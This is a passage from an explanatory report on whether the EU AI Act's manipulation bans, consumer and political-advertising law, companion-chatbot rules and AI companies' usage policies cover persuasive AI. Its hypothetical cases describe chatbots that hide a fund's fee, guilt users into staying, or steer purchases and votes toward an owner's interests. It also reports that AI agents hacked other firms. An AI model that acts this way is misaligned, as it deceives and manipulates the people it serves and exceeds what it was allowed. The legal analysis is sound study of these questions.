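The social or economic situations include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, and may include temporary ones such as unemployment or heavy debt. The Commission excludes loneliness on the grounds that anybody may feel it, although exploiting it could still break Article 5(1)(a). Having no capable AI isn't listed either. Many people without it would qualify because they are poor or old, but a healthy 40-year-old electrician who dislikes chatbots probably wouldn't.

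### Lawful persuasion and advertising

Neither ban covers lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, a persuader is open about what the system is for, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to judge it. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

Consent can affect whether a practice is lawful. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques on students who know about them and have freely agreed. Complying with other laws, such as those on data protection, also makes a practice more likely to be lawful.

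Under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising aren't manipulative in themselves. A company may therefore use AI to match its advertisements to people's preferences. But the Commission considers a system manipulative if it secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

This line is clear enough at the extremes, but less clear for a persuader who is open but whose interests conflict with the listener's. The Commission describes persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides, which doesn't fit most salesmen. The prosecutor who chose his tests to get convictions, for example, hid nothing from the judge but wasn't trying to help her.

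### Whether subliminal messages work

The fear of subliminal messages goes back to 1957, when James Vicary, an American market researcher, said he had flashed messages telling the audience at a New Jersey cinema to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola. Each message lasted about 1/3000 of a second, and he said they had raised popcorn sales by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. He never published proper data. In 1962 he told *Advertising Age* that he'd had too little data to be meaningful, and psychologists now generally treat the result as a fabrication.

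In 1958, Canada's public broadcaster tested subliminal messaging by flashing "Phone now" 352 times during a half-hour television program, but calls didn't increase. Many viewers wrote in to say they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the earlier cinema test.

In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested self-help tapes with hidden messages that were supposed to improve either memory or self-esteem. They gave the tapes to 237 people and swapped some of the labels. The hidden messages did not have the effects the makers claimed, but more than a third of the people believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

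Subliminal perception is real, though. If researchers flash the word "doctor" too briefly for people to notice and then show them "nurse", people often recognize the second word slightly faster. Such effects usually disappear in less than a second. In a 2006 experiment closer to advertising, Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the name of a brand of iced tea at Dutch students. This made thirsty students more likely to choose that brand over mineral water, but not students who weren't thirsty. The students chose almost immediately after the flashes, and the choice cost them nothing.

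Claims about larger effects have held up badly. In a 1996 experiment, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age then walked down a corridor more slowly. The words were visible, but the students didn't know what they were for. When Belgian researchers repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing, the effect disappeared. The effect came back in a second experiment, but only when the experimenters expected the students to walk slowly.

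A flashed message can therefore probably nudge someone who already wants a drink toward one drink over another, but this research provides no evidence that it could make a person sell a field. Chatbots that argue openly have far larger effects, mostly through claims that anyone can read.

The ban on subliminal techniques might still be worthwhile. It places little burden on honest companies, and the European Commission worries about methods that don't exist yet, such as a game headset that reads brain activity and trains players to reveal their bank details without knowing it. The Commission also interprets "subliminal" broadly enough to include distracting people with one thing so that they miss another. That would cover more effective methods than Vicary's, but it would also cover much ordinary shop design, so the ban's other conditions would have to determine which of these practices are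 prohibited.

### Images flashed too briefly to notice

Suppose a video service uses AI to flash "Borrow now" at viewers who are short of money. This is a subliminal technique meant to change what viewers do, and expensive loans could cause significant harm.

But the flashes probably don't work. If they don't change anyone's decision, they are unlikely to cause harm, so the company's best defense may be that its method is ineffective. A court would have to decide whether an ineffective attempt still breaks the ban.

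For advertisements like this one, an older rule is more useful. The EU's directive on audiovisual media already prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. That rule has no harm threshold and applies whether or not the advertiser uses AI.

### A chatbot that gives true facts for one side

A fund company's chatbot might tell a saver only true things but leave out the fund's high fee. If it says it works for the fund, it resembles a salesman, and the ban probably doesn't apply. If it presents itself as a neutral adviser, the case for applying the ban is much stronger, because the saver has a false belief about whom she is dealing with.

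The European Commission gives an authority some basis for a case even if every statement the chatbot made is true. It points out that under EU consumer law, accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. It also requires lawful persuaders to give people the relevant information, and a fee is surely relevant to a choice of fund. But the saver knew nothing about the fee before the conversation, so the chatbot may not have impaired her decision, only failed to improve it.

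The harm could be large enough to meet the ban's threshold of "significant harm". A fund that charges an extra percentage point a year leaves a person with about 18% less after 20 years than an otherwise identical fund.

Now suppose the chatbot argues for a political party and changes the user's vote. She has lost no money and suffered no injury. The Commission allows for wider social harm as well as harm to individuals, but it also says that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". The effect on each voter would hardly meet that standard, even if the chatbot had changed a million votes.

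### A companion that uses guilt

A companion chatbot uses a purposefully manipulative technique when it tells a user who wants to leave that it will be lonely without him. If the user can't resist, the company isn't excused just because he can see what the chatbot is doing.

He may well be able to resist. Even the most effective reply in the goodbye experiment delayed people only briefly, which isn't significant harm. The European Commission says that a companion may be human-like and engaging if it isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The Commission would take a different view of a companion that made users emotionally dependent and contributed to suicidal behavior.

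The same replies are more likely to break the law if the user is 14. Article 5(1)(b) specifically protects children, and the Commission says a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. The Commission is particularly concerned about systems that imitate emotions in ways that lead children to form unhealthy attachments or a distorted idea of relationships. A lonely widower gets this extra protection only if the system exploits a weakness that comes from his age, so loneliness alone does not qualify him.

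### Many small nudges

The last case is the free assistant that steers one purchase toward its owner's partners, costing each of its 100 million users $30 a year. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how many people a system harms, which counts against the company. But it also requires a significant effect on the individual, and $30 a year is probably too little for the ban to apply.

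The ban is more likely to apply if the small losses all fall on one person. An assistant that talks someone into wasting €5 a day costs her more than €1,800 a year. Recital 29 covers harm that accumulates over time, and the Commission says that brief, reversible effects can become significant if they happen often. An authority would still have to show that the nudges had more than a minor influence on her behavior.

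The ban is weakest against nudges that change opinions. The AI editors that slightly shifted people's posts caused no obvious harm to any author, but the shifts could add up across a social network. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Oxford-led researchers who studied these editors concluded that neither the AI Act nor the EU's law on online platforms directly addresses this kind of influence.

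### Criticism of the harm threshold

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticized the harm requirement in 2021, when the Act was still a draft. They argued that harm can build up without any single event being severe enough to count, which makes it difficult to prove. They also thought the draft would allow manipulation that was unlikely to harm an individual. In *Regulating the Unseen*, Denemark (2025) still finds "significant harm" ambiguous in the final Act. He is writing about disinformation, where it is especially hard to say who was harmed.

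The final text addresses part of this criticism by covering harm to groups, financial harm and unintended effects, and recital 29 deals with harm that accumulates over time. But the basic complaint still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that profiling people for political purposes could affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

This matters for the strategy-stealing assumption because an assistant that steers votes toward its owner's candidates may cause none of the harms the ban covers.

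The best defense of the harm threshold is that persuasion is everywhere and manipulation is hard to define. Without a threshold, an authority could threaten a company with a very large fine over a pushy shampoo advertisement. The European Commission also notes that other EU laws on consumers, data and online platforms still apply when the harm is too small for this ban.

On December 2, 2026, a new part of Article 5 began to prohibit AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) doesn't require proof of significant harm, which shows that lawmakers can write a ban without that threshold. This works because such images are fairly easy to recognize. A similar rule might work for a narrow kind of manipulation, such as a financial assistant that hides its commission, but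 it would be much harder to write one for manipulation in general.

### Proving that the AI caused it

An authority also has to connect the technique to the decision and the decision to the harm. This is difficult because people usually have several reasons for what they do, and the company holds most of the records. The European Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a company couldn't reasonably have foreseen, such as trouble in a user's personal life. A company that makes companion chatbots will often be able to point to such trouble, because unhappy people are among those most likely to want a companion.

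The Commission says a plausible causal link to harm is enough, even if the harm hasn't happened yet. It adds that a system's opacity can affect whether such a link is found, which might discourage companies from hiding how their systems work.

An authority could also run an experiment like the one with sponsored books, testing an investment assistant with and without its instructions to persuade. The results would be strong evidence of whether the instructions changed people's decisions. They wouldn't show which customers would have chosen differently, but the authority wouldn't need to know that if the law requires it to show only a likely effect. A customer suing over her own losses would have a harder case, because she would need to show that the instructions changed her own decision.

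### Enforcement and fines

Authorities could enforce the bans only from August 2, 2025, six months after the bans began to apply. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. For small companies the Act uses whichever figure is lower, so a companion app company with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €350,000.

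Several bodies enforce the ban. The Commission's AI Office oversees assistants that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities oversee most other systems, and a separate supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The AI Office would usually oversee a large AI company's chatbot, while a national authority would oversee a small firm's companion app built on another company's model.

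Some countries divide enforcement further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Ireland plans to make its central bank responsible for financial services and to assign other areas to the regulators for media, data protection and the workplace. A saver who thinks a chatbot misled her may have trouble working out where to complain. However, the AI Office has set up a confidential complaint tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

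The Act also excludes systems that a state uses only for defense or national security. Article 5 would therefore not apply to an EU government that used AI for psychological operations abroad.

No authority appears to have announced a case or an investigation under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum had found no enforcement of any of the Article 5 bans a year after they began to apply. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month, but Mondaq reports that the requests concerned security, safety and copyright. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office then began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

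The Commission has tended to act against harmful AI content under its law on online platforms rather than the AI Act. It opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Even on the day the ban on such images took effect, the Commission used the platform law to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps that make them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

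The lack of cases is weak evidence that companies are obeying the ban, because many of the authorities are new and some may have complaints they haven't made public. Without cases, no court has yet decided how much harm counts as significant, or whether a chatbot that tells only the truth can be deceptive.

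## Other laws and company rules against manipulation

Besides the AI Act, older laws on selling and elections could protect the retired bus driver even though she has no AI, because they regulate what a persuader does, whatever tools it uses. Most of the newer rules on chatbots protect only people who use chatbots.

### Selling and manipulative design

The broadest of the older laws is the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive selling to consumers. The directive applies before, during and after a sale, even if the seller is outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it.

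Under the directive, leaving out a fact that the average buyer needs can be unlawful, just as lying can. If a fund company's chatbot tells the bus driver only true things but hides the fee, an authority has to show that the omission was likely to make an average saver choose differently, but not that it caused significant harm, as the AI Act would require. The directive deals better with one-sided pitches than the AI Act does, and it protects her even if she doesn't use AI. But it covers only decisions about buying and selling, so it doesn't apply to attempts to manipulate her vote.

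Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, prohibits platforms from designing their sites in ways that deceive or manipulate users, whether or not they are selling something. However, the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* excludes any practice that the directive or EU data protection law covers, so Article 25 doesn't apply to most manipulation of consumers. It would give the bus driver some protection on a social network even if she never used AI there, but none when she answers the phone. A private chat with an assistant may also fall outside Article 25, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public.

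Article 25 doesn't seem to deter platforms much. In May 2025, the campaign group Bits of Freedom examined six platforms, including TikTok and Booking.com, and found that they still steered users toward choices that suited the platform, as EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025) reports.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would ban manipulative design by any company that deals with consumers online. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that in early December the Act still had to go through the EU's legislative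 procedure.

Under one part of the proposal, if a company offers an AI agent that can make contracts for its user and has a conflict of interest, such as payment from a seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation before buying. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) calls this the sharpest clause in the article on agents, but adds that the article doesn't apply to financial services. It therefore wouldn't cover an agent's biased choice of pension. The rule may also not cover an assistant that only recommends a product and leaves the user to buy it.

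The proposal would help some people whom the AI Act's rule on vulnerability does not cover. It would count as a vulnerability "any specific misfortune" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, which might include a widower's bereavement. Adults could switch off features that simulate personal relationships, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). But the Commission left out a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, although its impact assessment had favored one.

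In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Since 1980, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The assistant that costs each of its 100 million users $30 a year might therefore break this law, although it would probably fall outside the AI Act's ban.

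For example, in September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had used confusing screens to sign people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. One button for declining Prime was labeled "No, I don't want Free Shipping." The FTC required Amazon to provide a clear button for declining and to make cancelling as easy as joining. Amazon neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Amazon Settles FTC Lawsuit Highlighting Regulatory Scrutiny of Subscription Practices* (2025).

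About $1.5 billion of the money was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or roughly $43 each, so American law can deal with small losses spread across many people. But the case took more than two years, and the whole settlement was less than 6% of a year's revenue from Prime subscriptions.

The FTC might find it harder to punish a company for a manipulative chatbot. The $1 billion penalty in the settlement was for alleged violations of a separate law on online subscriptions, as Alston & Bird (2025) explain, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 alone. The FTC also had internal documents in which Amazon's employees called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". A company whose software learned the same tricks from sales figures might have no such documents.

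Section 5 of the FTC Act protects the bus driver whether or not she uses AI, as long as a business is trying to sell her something. It doesn't cover political campaigns, and the FTC has no authority over banks.

### Political advertising

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 has applied to political advertising since October 10, 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label that names its sponsor and any election it concerns, and a notice that includes how much the sponsor spent. In the three months before an election, advertising firms may not work for foreign sponsors. The regulation doesn't restrict what an advertisement says, so it allows manipulative advertisements that are correctly labeled.

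The rules on targeting are stricter. A campaign can use personal data to target someone with online advertisements only if it collected the data from that person and they gave separate, explicit consent to its use in political advertising. Osborne Clarke add that campaigns can't profile people using sensitive data, such as their religion or health, or target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. These rules protect people who never use AI by making it harder for campaigns to find the voters most worth talking to, though probably not harder to persuade them.

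It isn't clear how the regulation applies to a party that runs its own chatbot. Its definition of political advertising covers messages sent "by any means", including those a party produces in-house. But the duty to label falls on firms that publish advertising as a service, and a party talking to voters through its own software may not count as one.

Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on October 6, 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed the regulation's "unworkable requirements" and said that people and candidates can still post about politics. Google had announced a similar withdrawal in 2024, according to Value the Markets' *Meta will cease political ads in European Union by fall*.

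These withdrawals go further than the regulation, and they affect weak persuaders as well as powerful ones. Residents who want to oppose a data center can no longer buy a Facebook advertisement about it, while a developer with a thousand undisclosed AI accounts can keep posting until it gets caught. The residents may not have lost much, because political advertising usually achieves little.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. State laws on AI in politics mostly concern fake images, video and sound. By 2024, some states required disclaimers on such material and others, such as Minnesota, effectively banned it, according to Campaigns & Elections' *The State of AI Regulation in 2024*. These laws protect anyone who sees the material, but they don't apply to a chatbot that argues in text without imitating anybody.

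### Chatbots and companions

Most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI, CBS News reported in October 2026. Voters could easily miss the switch from a person to an AI. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when somebody replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026).

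Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead Californians about whether it is a bot, if the aim is to deceive them about what it says in order to sell something or influence a vote. This is one of the few chatbot rules that protect people who never choose to use AI. But it requires proof of intent, and it may not cover ordinary text messages because it applies to public websites and apps. Disclosing that the bot is a bot is also enough to comply, and the labeling experiments suggest that a disclosed bot would be just as persuasive.

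Phone calls have a stricter rule. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under an older law on automated calls, so callers who use them generally need a person's consent before calling a mobile phone. The bus driver benefits from this rule even without recognizing the voice as artificial, but swindlers ignore it.

California's law on companion chatbots has applied since January 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the companion has to suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The law doesn't stop a companion from making an adult feel guilty about leaving.

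China's rules on human-like interaction services came into force on July 15, 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft went further than California's law. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and it required companies to let users leave easily. Such a ban would directly cover the replies in the goodbye experiment.

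Both sets of companion rules could help the widower who talks to a chatbot every evening, but they don't help the bus driver, because she doesn't use a companion chatbot.

### Limits set by free-speech law

The First Amendment makes it hard for American lawmakers to restrict political persuasion. It doesn't protect false or misleading advertising for products, so the FTC can act against a company whose chatbot makes false claims about a fund. But it often protects even lies in politics. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal, and most of the justices were wary of giving the government a general power to punish falsehoods. In 2025, a federal judge struck down, on First Amendment grounds, a California law against deceptive AI content about elections.

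A ban on persuading voters with true but selective facts would be even harder to defend, because most campaigning does this. It would also be dangerous, since the officials who enforced it would decide which political arguments were manipulative and might punish their critics first.

Disclosure laws have a better chance of surviving in court. American courts have often let governments require advertisements to include factual statements and political advertisements to name who paid for them. In experiments, publishing a chatbot's instructions worked far better than a label, but a law forcing campaigns to do so would demand much more of them, and a court might well reject it.

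Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that stage that a companion chatbot's output was protected, and let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide continue. Even if the output isn't protected in its own right, a campaign could argue that the chatbot was expressing the campaign's views.

European governments have more freedom to act. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that such a ban could stop wealthy groups from dominating public debate, a concern similar to the worry that persuaders with capable AI could have an advantage over people without it.

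### What AI companies forbid

The First Amendment restricts governments, so AI companies can ban political persuasion even where lawmakers can't. Some companies have also tested how persuasive their models are before releasing them.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks. OpenAI compared its models' arguments with those of people on a Reddit debating forum, and said it wouldn't release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework, so a high persuasion score no longer blocked a release. It said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and by investigating abuse. OpenAI made this change before the experiments in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters.

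Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. Google tests this partly by comparing people who talk to a model with people who get information without AI. It reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the threshold.

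Such a threshold could protect people who never use AI, because the company applies it before anyone can use the model to persuade them. But Google chooses the threshold and runs the tests. A model that slightly shifted the views of a million voters might also stay below it, for much the same reason that it would escape the AI Act's ban.

Usage policies restrict what customers do with a model after its release. OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed its policy that year to allow more political work, but still bans deception and the targeting of voters. The companies use automated monitoring and investigators to find violations, and their main penalty is closing the account. Someone who gets texts from a campaign that violates a policy can report it, but can't make the company act.

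In January 2024, OpenAI suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The group behind the bot had already asked the developer to run it on openly released models instead, and the bot stayed online in that form until the developer took it down.

Anyone who downloads an open model can do the same, and can add software that makes the model more persuasive. The license may prohibit deception, but the company that made the model can't see what it does on someone else's computer and has no account to close. Some services already make it easier for campaigns to run their own models. The head of Akillion, a platform that lets people do this, told KERA News that many of his clients were running for office.

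Laws that regulate the persuader still apply when the persuader uses an open model. A fund company that hides its fee breaks the same EU directive whether it uses ChatGPT, a downloaded model or a salesman, but an authority can enforce the directive only if it can find out who sent the message.
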